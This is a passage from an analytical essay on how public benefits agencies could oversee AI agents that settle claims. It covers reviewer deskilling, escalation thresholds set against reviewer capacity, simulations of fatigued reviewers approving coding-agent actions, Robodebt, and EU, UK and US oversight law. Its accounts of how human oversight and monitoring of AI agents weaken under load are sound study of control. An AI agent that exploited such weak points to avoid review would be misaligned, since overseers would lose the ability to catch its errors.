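Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may just have changed their habits. A later Norwegian trial gives this some support. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

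| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after it stopped using AI than before it started. Pedersen and colleagues think the results may differ from Poland's because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any effect might therefore wear off once doctors stop using AI. But the Norwegian trial could have missed a real decline, since its confidence interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

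Other medical evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after AI was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that result reassuring. However, the doctors might have improved over the three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

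The Polish result is more relevant to a benefits agency, because an agency that adopts agents would presumably keep using them. It may even understate the risk, since the Polish doctors still carried out every examination themselves, while an officer under oversight by exception stops deciding ordinary claims. But spotting a growth on a moving image is very different from reading a payslip, and none of these studies followed caseworkers.

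An agency could test its own reviewers by giving them a set of ordinary claims with known answers before it introduces the agents, and an equally difficult set a year later. Officers who still decide ordinary claims could take both tests, to show how much of any change in the reviewers' scores has causes other than overseeing exceptions.

### Can agencies preserve the skills that matter?

The usual remedy is to reserve some ordinary cases for staff. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, and Mitchell and colleagues want people to do their underlying task regularly without AI. In the invented service, ten reviewers could each spend three hours a week on 12 ordinary claims. That would take 30 hours, but the low-threshold queue already takes 290 of their 300 hours, so the service would need an eleventh reviewer. Reviewers would have to decide each claim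 before seeing the agents' answer, and someone would have to tell them when they were wrong, since Bainbridge thinks people learn only with feedback. If the agency chose the claims at random from those the agents had settled, the reviewers' decisions would also help it estimate how many problem cases the agents miss.

This is a sensible proposal, but the evidence for it is weak. The Norwegian doctors' results suggest that people can perform well again once they go back to working unaided, though they don't show how much practice is enough. But in the Polish study, doctors did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period (47%) without AI, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, handling a few ordinary claims a week might not be enough. The unaided examinations were routine work rather than training, however, so practice with feedback might work better.

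Some lost skills may not matter. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, describe "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably and give their attention to something else. They compare this to calculators and autopilot. They consider it unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need if the tool is missing or wrong. A benefits officer who can no longer calculate an award by hand has probably lost little, since software can check the arithmetic. But she still needs to know what a plausible income history looks like, because the agents will sometimes get an applicant's history wrong.

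Van de Sande and colleagues go too far when they say that the Polish study shows reallocation already happening. The study found a fall in detection, but it didn't measure whether doctors had become better at anything else. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so they may have been missing mainly less serious growths, but they found too few advanced adenomas to settle the matter. In their published reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their work as hypothesis-generating and say that better trials must first establish whether the effect is real.

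Defenders of automation can also reply that staff who decide every case get tired and make mistakes too. Budzyń and colleagues cite a large trial in which about a quarter of endoscopists fell short of the recommended detection rate. In SNAP, where caseworkers decide the claims, the national payment error rate is above 10%, although some of those errors occur because households fail to report information. These figures don't show how much fatigue contributed, but they show that manual casework is far from perfect. An agency could therefore lose some of its reviewers' skill and still make fewer errors overall if its automated agents were good enough.

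## The case for matching escalations to reviewer capacity

People who want to match escalations to reviewer capacity think it makes little sense to call a threshold safe or unsafe without considering who will review the cases. The same agents, handling the same claims at the same threshold, might protect claimants well in an office with ten reviewers but badly in one with two. The evidence for this view is arithmetic and simulations, and none of the simulations concerns public benefits.

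### Adding the reviewer to the cost rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's cost rule for escalation assumes that the reviewer always gets the case right. To drop that assumption, let $p$ now be the chance that a case has a problem, $r$ the chance that the reviewer catches the problem, $H$ the harm avoided by catching it, and $c$ the cost of the review.

If the agents settle the case, the expected harm is $pH$. If they escalate it, the agency pays $c$, and the harm still happens whenever the reviewer overlooks the problem, so the expected cost is $c + p(1-r)H$. Escalating is cheaper when

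$$p \times r \times H > c.$$

If a review costs £15 and catching a problem avoids £600 of harm, the agents should escalate any case with more than a 3.1% chance of being a problem, provided that reviewers catch 80% of problems. If reviewers catch only 40%, the threshold rises to 6.25%. Halving the share of problems that reviewers catch raises the threshold as much as doubling the cost of a review.

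$H$ covers only the harm that a review can still prevent, so it shrinks if the case waits too long in a queue. The rule also leaves out the harm reviewers cause by overturning sound decisions. If they overturned 1% of sound decisions and each error cost £600, the threshold for the more reliable reviewers would rise from 3.1% to 4.3%.

### When reliability depends on workload

The bigger difficulty is that $r$ probably falls as the workload grows. Suppose the invented service with 10,000 cases a week has two reviewers with 60 hours between them. At the high threshold, they can spend about 16 minutes on each of 218 cases. At the low threshold, they have about three minutes for each of 1,160. For illustration, unhurried reviewers might catch 80% of the problem cases they see and rushed ones 40%.

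At the high threshold, the agents escalate 120 problem cases and the reviewers stop 96 of them. At the low threshold, the agents escalate 180 and the reviewers stop only 72. The rushed reviewers stop 24 of the 60 additional cases, but they stop 48 fewer of the 120 that the high threshold would also have escalated.

The cost rule would not have warned the agency about this. Of the 942 extra cases, 6.4% are problem cases, which is just above the 6.25% threshold for reviewers who catch 40%. Taken one at a time, then, the extra cases look barely worth escalating on average. But each one also takes time away from the others. If $P$ is the number of problem cases already in the queue, and $\Delta r$ is the amount by which one more case lowers the reviewers' chance of catching each of them, the agents should escalate that case only when

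$$p \times r \times H > c + P \times H \times \Delta r.$$

In the example, the last term averages about £31 for each extra case, which is twice the £15 that the review itself costs.

Hiring more reviewers changes the answer. The table's assumed catch rate rises in a straight line from 40% at three minutes a case to 80% at 15 minutes, and stays there for longer reviews.

| Reviewers | Minutes per case at the low threshold | Problem cases stopped, low threshold | Problem cases stopped, high threshold |
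|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 72 | 96 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 91 | 96 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 100 | 96 |
| 10 | 15.5 | 144 | 96 |

The low threshold does better than the high one once reviewers can catch more than 53% of the problem cases it sends them, which here takes five reviewers. With ten, the service stops 48 more problem cases a week than it would at the high threshold. The 942 extra reviews cost £14,130 and avoid £28,800 of harm. So matching escalations to capacity can be a reason to hire reviewers as well as to raise the threshold.

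### Turan's simulation

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026), an independent researcher, simulated this trade-off for AI coding agents, which may need a person's approval because they can delete files or publish code. Turan labelled 125 possible actions by hand: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Many were deliberately hard to classify, such as harmless commands that look alarming and disguised harmful ones. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. Actions that scored at or above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer.

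The reviewer's reliability depends on $\ell$, the number of actions escalated so far, and on a capacity $C$:

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\big).$$

The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first $C$ reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each additional review until it reaches a floor of 20% after forty more. Turan varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the software allowed them or because the reviewer missed them.

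| Reviewer capacity ($C$) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that got through at the best rate | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending the reviewer everything was worse than sending somewhat less. Turan, who did not measure fatigue in anyone, stresses that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The formula also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, so the share of dangerous actions that get through would probably be higher with real people.

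Capacity made more difference than the threshold did. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who saw everything let 39% of dangerous actions through, a better result than reviewers with a capacity of 10 or 25 achieved at their best thresholds. The best escalation rate was also far above the point where fatigue began. For a reviewer who starts to tire after 10 reviews, the best rate still meant 80 reviews, because even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous actions and the count does not account for the reviewer's time. The simulation therefore does not support a rule that agents should stop escalating as soon as reviewers begin to tire.

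The result also depends on case order. In Turan's model, a case can only weaken the review of cases that come after it. If the reviewer took the riskiest actions first, adding low-risk ones at the end would not weaken the review of the riskier ones and would sometimes catch a problem. A benefits office can sort a day's claims by risk score, which a coding agent waiting for approval can't easily do with its requests. Over-escalation may therefore do less harm in a benefits office than in Turan's simulation, as long as the longer queue doesn't make reviewers rush the first cases or leave them tired the next day.

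The percentages don't carry over to public services, because two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, compared with 2% of cases in the invented service. The labels were also one person's judgment. To see how much such labels are open to dispute, Turan had language models relabel the actions while playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Overall agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The personas are only a substitute for human raters.

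Turan limits the argument to judgments with no objective answer. Where the right answer eventually becomes known, as with bank fraud, Turan would measure how often the software and the person are right and use whichever is right more often. Many benefits errors can be checked this way, since wage records can later show what a claimant earned. An agency can therefore measure its reviewers' reliability instead of assuming it.

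### Models of tired and busy reviewers

Turan takes the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system, FALCON, belongs to a line of research called learning to defer, in which developers train software to decide whether the AI or a person should answer each case. Most of this research assumes the person's accuracy never changes, but FALCON also counts how many cases the person has handled in the session.

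In the simulation, the person's accuracy climbs during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. After the peak, accuracy at a workload of $\rho$ cases is

$$w(\rho) = w_{\text{base}} + \frac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(\rho - m)}},$$

where $w_{\text{peak}}$ and $w_{\text{base}}$ are the highest and lowest levels, $m$ is the midpoint of the decline and $k$ is its steepness. FALCON learns by trial and error. It earns a reward for each correct answer, whether from the AI or the person, and incurs a growing penalty if the person's share of the work goes above or below a set range.

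Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four image-sorting tasks, including slides of colon tissue and photographs that convey emotions. Its accuracy was 0.9 to 3 percentage points higher than the best rival's, averaged over different divisions of work between person and AI. In further tests, where every system had trained on the fatigue pattern it would face, FALCON led by 0.8 points when people barely tired and by 5 points when they tired quickly. Tracking fatigue therefore seems worthwhile mainly when fatigue is severe.

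The people in these tests were simulated too, and every case tired them equally, however hard it was. The one link to real reviewers is a curve from a 1997 study by Cowley and Gale, in which radiologists' rate of correct recall on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. Turan's formula is much steeper, with a reviewer falling from 100% to 20% in forty cases. If benefits reviewers caught 78% of problem cases at the high threshold and 66% at the low one, they would stop more at the low threshold, about 119 compared with 94. Mammograms are very different from rent claims, but the comparison suggests that the case for a higher threshold depends more on reviewers having three minutes a case than on ordinary tiredness.

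A public body that copied FALCON would also have a fairness problem. Since the system accounts for how much work the reviewer has already done, two people with identical claims could be treated differently. A reviewer might see the claim that arrived at nine in the morning, while the agents settled the one that arrived at four. This may improve average accuracy, but it would be hard to justify to the second claimant. Limiting each reviewer's daily load would let the agency keep the same threshold all day.

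*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that distributes fraud alerts among a team of analysts and an AI classifier under fixed limits of this kind. DeCCaF first uses past decisions to estimate how likely each analyst is to be right about a particular alert. It then assigns a whole batch of alerts at once, choosing the allocation with the lowest expected cost of error that keeps everyone within their limit. The limits apply to each batch because, as Alves and colleagues point out, work that is balanced over a month can still be uneven from day to day. Managers can change the limits when staff are away, without retraining the system.

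Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF with nine simulated analysts on synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of which were fraudulent. DeCCaF reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average. In one scenario, where a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a wrongly rejected application, it did no better than assigning the alerts at random.

With DeCCaF, an agency might be able to raise $r$ without hiring anyone, for example by sending self-employed people's claims to the reviewers who handle them best. However, the best analysts could end up with the hardest cases and look worse in their performance figures. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly selected cases so that managers can compare their performance fairly. DeCCaF does not choose the threshold, because another model has already raised the alerts, and it does not model fatigue.

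### A maximum load for each reviewer

Reid and colleagues warn that activity compounds as an organisation adds agents. They recommend defining the maximum load that a reviewer can sustain in a given period, with a separate figure for each level of risk. For instance, a benefits office might decide that one person can properly review 15 refusals or 40 mismatched addresses a day.

Under this proposal, if escalations exceed reviewers' capacity, the system would slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. It would not raise the escalation threshold, so the agents would have to work at the reviewers' pace and the excess cases would not go through unreviewed. In a benefits office, pausing the agents that do routine rechecks might free reviewers for new claims with little harm to anyone. Slowing down new claims would leave people waiting for rent money, and the agency would have to count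 that wait as a harm.

One of the tests that Reid and colleagues propose could help an agency find the right maximum load, which they don't specify. Assessors with plenty of time would first establish the right answer in a set of past cases. The agency would then give those cases to reviewers working at their normal load and count how many problems they caught. Repeating the test at several loads would show how $r$ changes with workload, which Turan and Zhang and colleagues had to assume.

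### Who pays for the limit

Many people would object to putting a price on $H$. A figure of £600 might cover a month's lost rent support, but not the eviction that could follow. The assumed price can also determine the result. Turan gave letting through an action that should be blocked 50 times the weight of a false alarm. Before the model included fatigue, the best policy under this weighting was to escalate almost everything, and Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would have changed this. In the main setting that Alves and colleagues use, wrongly rejecting an honest applicant has less than 6% of the weight of missing a fraud. A benefits agency that used this ratio would be treating the wrongful refusal of a family as a minor harm.

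Supporters of the cost rule can reply that every threshold implies a price on preventing a problem case. If the invented service could hire ten reviewers but chose two and the high threshold, it would save £14,130 a week and let 48 more problem cases stand. It would be acting as if preventing each one were worth less than about £294. This is a good reason to make the price explicit, but it doesn't show that money is the right measure. At a 5% chance of a problem and an 80% catch rate, the rule would escalate a claim with £600 at stake and settle one with £200, even though the smaller sum might matter more to the person who needs it.

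The rule also gives the least review to the people reviewers serve worst. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of problems in most claims but only 40% where the documents are in a language they don't read. With a 5% chance of a problem and £600 at stake, reviewing an ordinary claim avoids £24 of expected harm, so the agents escalate it. Reviewing the other claim avoids £12, less than the review costs, so the agents settle it. If the agency takes $r$ as given, it denies these claimants the protection of review because it lacks translators. It should fix a low $r$ before using it to set a threshold.

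Critics also say that a capacity limit makes protection depend on the budget, but protection depends on the budget without a limit too. Two reviewers can properly examine 240 cases a week. If they receive 1,160, they will neglect most of them, and it is better to choose the 240 by risk than by order of application. However, managers and claimants' advocates can see an overflowing queue, while a higher threshold hides the same cases and makes an understaffed service look well run. An agency that raised its threshold for lack of staff could at least publish how many cases it would have escalated with enough reviewers.

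Reid and colleagues advise keeping human review for high-impact or irreversible actions, which partly answers both objections. A benefits agency could require a person to review every refusal, whatever the cost rule implied, and ration only the remaining reviews. If it refused 300 claims a week and each review took 15 minutes, it would need two and a half reviewers for refusals. An agency with only two would have to hire, delay some decisions or automate less. If it told the two reviewers to work faster instead, an official would still approve every refusal issued, but the reviewers would catch fewer of the wrong ones.

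## The case for institutional safeguards over reliance on reviewers

If two reviewers hurry through 300 refusals a week, their office can still tell the public that an official approves every one. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such assurances are themselves harmful because they make a poor system look safe. He wants an agency's leaders to justify the whole system before anyone relies on staff to catch its mistakes.

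### Why Green distrusts human oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes entirely on its own. Fourteen stress that officials can depart from the software's advice, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green thinks all three approaches expect too much of people. An agency can get around a restriction on fully automated decisions by having somebody click "approve". Letting officials depart from advice helps only if they can tell good advice from bad, and Green concludes from research up to 2021 that they usually can't. The policies that ask for "meaningful" involvement never define that term.

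This claim is a little too sweeping. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. But his practical conclusion depends only on the weaker claim that an agency shouldn't assume review works until it has checked.

Green also worries about who gets the blame. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and a detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough but holds the chief and the system's suppliers more responsible.

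A benefits reviewer could end up in the detective's position. If she corrects the address on a rent claim but overlooks the outdated income figure, her name is on the award. She didn't choose the threshold, write the agents' instructions or decide that 15 minutes was long enough.

Green's argument needs some adjustment for oversight by exception, because he was writing about officials who take part in every decision, such as judges who see a risk score before sentencing. In the invented service, staff never see at least 8,840 of the week's 10,000 cases, so no reviewer can be blamed for a missed case. The agency can still offer false comfort by announcing, truthfully, that staff review everything the system flags, without saying how many problem cases the system fails to flag.

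### What an agency would have to show first

Green proposes two stages. In the first, the agency publishes a written case for using the software. He thinks some uses, including police facial recognition, should be off limits however accurate the software is. Whether other uses are justified depends on how much discretion the decision needs and whether rigorous tests have shown the software to be trustworthy.

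| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Software not shown to be trustworthy | Mainly or only people | Only people |
| Software shown to be trustworthy | Mainly or only software | Mainly or only people |

Where the table allows a mixture of people and software but favours people, Green would leave the decision entirely to people unless research shows that the software improves their decisions.

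So he accepts that well-tested software could settle some cases, such as working out a rent award from agreed facts, which needs little discretion. He warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. Deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing a deadline needs more discretion. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, found a similar divide at a Canadian child welfare agency. Language models could help track a family's progress towards set goals, but they missed developments that only a social worker's judgment would pick up, which is where staff would have wanted help.

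Green's approach would also fill a gap in the Department of Transportation debate, because it would require an agency to show in advance that a type of decision was benign, instead of relying on a score calculated when each decision is made.

The agency would also have to show that its reviewers can do their job. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public, because these are quick to run, and then with the staff who would use the system. Monitoring would continue after launch. For oversight by exception, the tests would have to cover the agents as well as the reviewers.

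In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body approves or rejects the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, does this for surveillance technology. City departments publish reports on the proposed uses and their effects, and the city council discusses them at a public meeting before it decides. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests something like the public comment procedure US agencies follow when making regulations.

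Supporters of automation can object that this holds new systems to a standard that existing casework doesn't meet. If the agents would make fewer mistakes than caseworkers, a slow approval process also harms people. Green replies that an agency can turn down an algorithm and still reform in other ways, but this is little help to a claimant in this month's backlog. As a compromise, the agency could run the agents alongside staff during the approval process, with staff still deciding every claim. It would wait longer for its savings but would get the evidence Green asks for.

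When reviewers see only exceptions, monitoring after launch may matter more than laboratory tests beforehand, because those tests can't show how reviewers will perform after two years of such work.

### Robodebt and the faulty rule

Better reviewers would not help much if the rule they apply is wrong, as it was in Australia's Robodebt scheme. The scheme began in 2015 and tried to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It used data matching and simple arithmetic, not AI agents.

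Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight. The Department of Human Services took each person's yearly income from tax records and divided it by 26, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains. If the result didn't match what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt.

Suppose a student works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then stops work, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she has no income. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 across the whole year, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed for. According to an article on Austaxpolicy, many recipients don't work standard full-time hours, and students are particularly exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

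AI agents could apply the same rule without making any mistakes of their own. The tax figure and the division would be correct, and the file would be complete. Two models that checked the sum would agree, possibly with high confidence. A fixed escalation rule might still send the largest debts to a reviewer, but she would see a tax record that appeared to contradict the claimant. If her job was to check whether the agents had followed the rule for calculating debts, she would confirm the debt, and lowering the escalation threshold until staff saw every case would not solve this.

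The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that income averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act. The preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. Information Age puts the number of people who received debt notices higher, at 526,000.

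The fault was known for most of this time. The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled against the use of averaging. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the department neither appealed his decisions nor applied their reasoning to other cases. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, where the findings would have become public. Without one, other recipients had little chance of hearing about the decisions.

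The Federal Court found the Robodebt scheme unlawful in late 2019, as Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, recalled in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

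Robodebt is a problem for supporters of institutional safeguards too, because Australia already had many of them. The Royal Commission's report has a section on checks that might have stopped the scheme but did not or could not, including government lawyers, the tribunal and the Commonwealth Ombudsman. Green's second stage might have failed in the same way, since Cabinet, an accountable body, had already adopted the scheme as a budget measure.

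His first stage would have had a better chance if it had required the department to publish its legal advice and test the averaging rule. The Royal Commission recommended a similar legal safeguard, under which new budget proposals would have to state whether they need a change in the law, and ministers would see any legal advice on that question. It also wanted better ways for front-line staff to tell managers about problems. A reviewer in the rent office would likewise need a way to escalate a suspect rule as well as a suspect claim.

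Holding individuals responsible took even longer. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, appeared more than six years after the government stopped using income averaging.

### Can agents lawfully settle a case that nobody sees?

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, override a decision and stop the system. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which people must confirm each result before anyone acts on it.

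A rent claim could comply with Article 14 even if no person saw it. But overseers must be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Staff who see only escalated cases would struggle to notice a fault that keeps cases below the escalation threshold, so an agency would probably also have to examine some cases settled without escalation.

Article 26, also on the European Commission's site, requires the agency that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell claimants they are subject to it. If the agency has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the system. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft law for putting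 little emphasis on what overseers are responsible for. Article 26 partly addresses this by describing who overseers should be, but it doesn't set a maximum workload or a minimum catch rate.

These duties will apply to benefits systems from 2 December 2027, under amendments that the European Union adopted in 2026. A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agency that launched a rent pipeline in November 2027 and made no significant design changes could run it for more than two and a half years before Articles 14 and 26 applied.

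The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already applies, and it is stricter about individual decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A refusal of rent support that no official saw would clearly qualify. The agency would need an exception, most likely a national law that authorises the practice and protects claimants' interests.

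The Court of Justice of the European Union broadened the reach of Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that it only supplied scores and lenders made the decisions. By the same reasoning, the decision on an escalated claim might still count as automated if reviewers nearly always accept the agents' recommendation. But the case concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it's uncertain how far the reasoning extends to claims that a public body escalates to its own reviewers.

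The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is more permissive. It treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it, and it allows most significant decisions of this kind with safeguards. The person affected must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Agents could therefore usually settle a rent claim alone and lawfully if the claimant could have a person review it afterwards, but a disability claim would need a firmer legal basis.

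In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and provide suitable human oversight. People affected should have a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The memorandum doesn't require an official to see every case, and it doesn't directly bind the state agencies that decide SNAP claims.

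None of these rules would automatically forbid the invented service. The British and American rules in particular leave much of a claimant's protection until after the decision, and she has to request it.

### Routes that bypass the threshold

A claimant who knows she can ask for a human reviewer can get her case reviewed, whatever score the agents gave it. The Royal Commission recommended that departments say on their websites when they use automated decisions, explain in plain language how the process works and give people a clear way to seek review. It also wanted more face-to-face help for vulnerable people and suggested a national phone line for advocates. Such a line could be especially good at exposing faulty rules, because an adviser who has met ten students with the same puzzling debt may recognise a pattern that no single student could see.

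A reviewer who looks at a case again may repeat the original mistake, because they still have to judge whether the software was right. Green expects little from human intervention after the decision for this reason. An agency could reduce the risk by having the reviewer decide the claim from the documents before seeing the agents' answer.

An independent tribunal can also reject the rule itself, as Carney did. The ruling helps people other than the person who appealed only if the agency acts on it. The Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia, which now runs the payments, alert senior officials to tribunal decisions that raise significant legal questions. It also wanted the tribunal's successor to publish important first-tier decisions on social security, so that a department could no longer keep them from the public by declining to appeal.

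Outside audit doesn't depend on anyone complaining. The Royal Commission proposed a body with the power to audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and ease of use, as well as their technical workings. It also wanted departments to open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. An auditor who had seen the averaging rule could have found the fault by applying it to the student above, using simple arithmetic. A multi-agent system would be harder to audit, because the auditor would need to run test claims through the whole pipeline as well as read the rules.

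Finally, someone has to be able to switch the system off, preferably a person whose budget doesn't depend on the system's savings. *High-stakes team based public sector decision making and AI oversight*, a position paper, notes that theories of oversight tend to assume one decision-maker, whereas hierarchical teams often make decisions in public services. In the rent office, a reviewer might be able to stop a single payment, her manager to suspend a rule and a regulator to suspend the whole system. Each would need a plan for the claims that keep arriving. The office could continue existing awards and put its staff on the most urgent new claims, but with two reviewers it would soon fall behind.

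### Late appeals and people who never appeal

The main weakness of appeals is that they put the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Green notes that many won't have the means or knowledge to ask for a review, and that those who do ask may wait a long time for a remedy.

Robodebt bears this out. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who couldn't respond to the department's letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Markers on people's files were supposed to exclude some vulnerable recipients from the scheme or get them extra help, but the department applied them inconsistently and they often lapsed. Other people paid, and Information Age reports that some took out loans, used credit cards or drew down their pension savings to do so. The department continued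 averaging for about two years after Carney's 2017 decisions.

Appeals alone might correct few of the cases that agents miss. At the high threshold, the agents in the invented service miss 80 problem cases a week. As a rough calculation, suppose half of these leave the claimant with too little money, and one in ten of those claimants appeals and wins. Appeals would then correct four of the 80.

However, those four could help many other people if the agency looked for the cause. Over ten weeks it would have 40 successful appeals. If 25 of them involved the same misread type of payslip, the agency could fix the fault and reopen every claim it had affected, including those of people who never complained. The Australian government eventually did something similar when it cancelled everyone's averaged debts, whether or not they had appealed.

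This approach still misses faults that mainly affect people who don't appeal. If the agents misread documents in a particular language, and the decision letters are only in English, the agency may receive no appeals. To find these errors, and overpayments that nobody reports, the agency would have to check a sample of settled cases itself.

Delay is easier to deal with. The Royal Commission recommended that, where the law allows, Services Australia stop recovering a debt while someone is disputing it. A rent office could likewise keep paying an existing award until a person had reviewed a proposed cut. The office would sometimes pay people who turned out not to qualify, and it might never get the money back. But because it would bear the cost of a slow review, it would have a reason to hurry. New applicants would gain much less, because they have no existing award to continue and their rent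 may fall due long before anyone hears the appeal.

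## Whether staff stay attentive to the cases they are sent

Appeals help only the people who complain, so most claimants whose cases go wrong in the invented service depend on a reviewer to notice. Several of the calculations above assume that an unhurried reviewer catches 80% of the problem cases she opens. Nobody appears to have measured this rate in a benefits office that uses AI agents. The nearest evidence comes from clinics, laboratories, two public services that each used a single algorithm, and people who supervise AI agents that write software.

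### Ignoring a flag and not looking at all

In the rent claim with the mismatched address, alert fatigue could lead a reviewer to ignore the alert and click past the mismatch. A reviewer might instead correct the address but never open the payslips because the system didn't flag them, which would be automation complacency.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error from research on automation bias. A person makes an omission error by overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error by acting on a wrong recommendation. A benefits reviewer could make both errors on one claim, by cutting an award because the agents wrongly recommend it and by missing an unflagged mistake elsewhere in the file.

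Managers can spot dismissed flags more easily than missed checks. Software logs each flag and each click, so an agency can count dismissals, but a check that nobody made usually leaves no record.

Reviewers can become complacent about the unflagged parts of escalated claims, and about the settled claims if a manager asks them to monitor them.

### More reminders, fewer accepted

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) reports on 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City. From January 2010 to June 2013, they received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

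The researchers tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One was overload, in which people get too much information to pick out what matters. The other was desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been receiving it.

The results fit overload better. For each additional reminder that clinicians received per patient visit, their acceptance rate was 30% lower (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). Clinicians above the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted about 16% of them, compared with 27% for those below it. About a quarter of reminders had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year, and the acceptance rate was 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats. The number of patient visits a clinician handled in a year made no clear difference.

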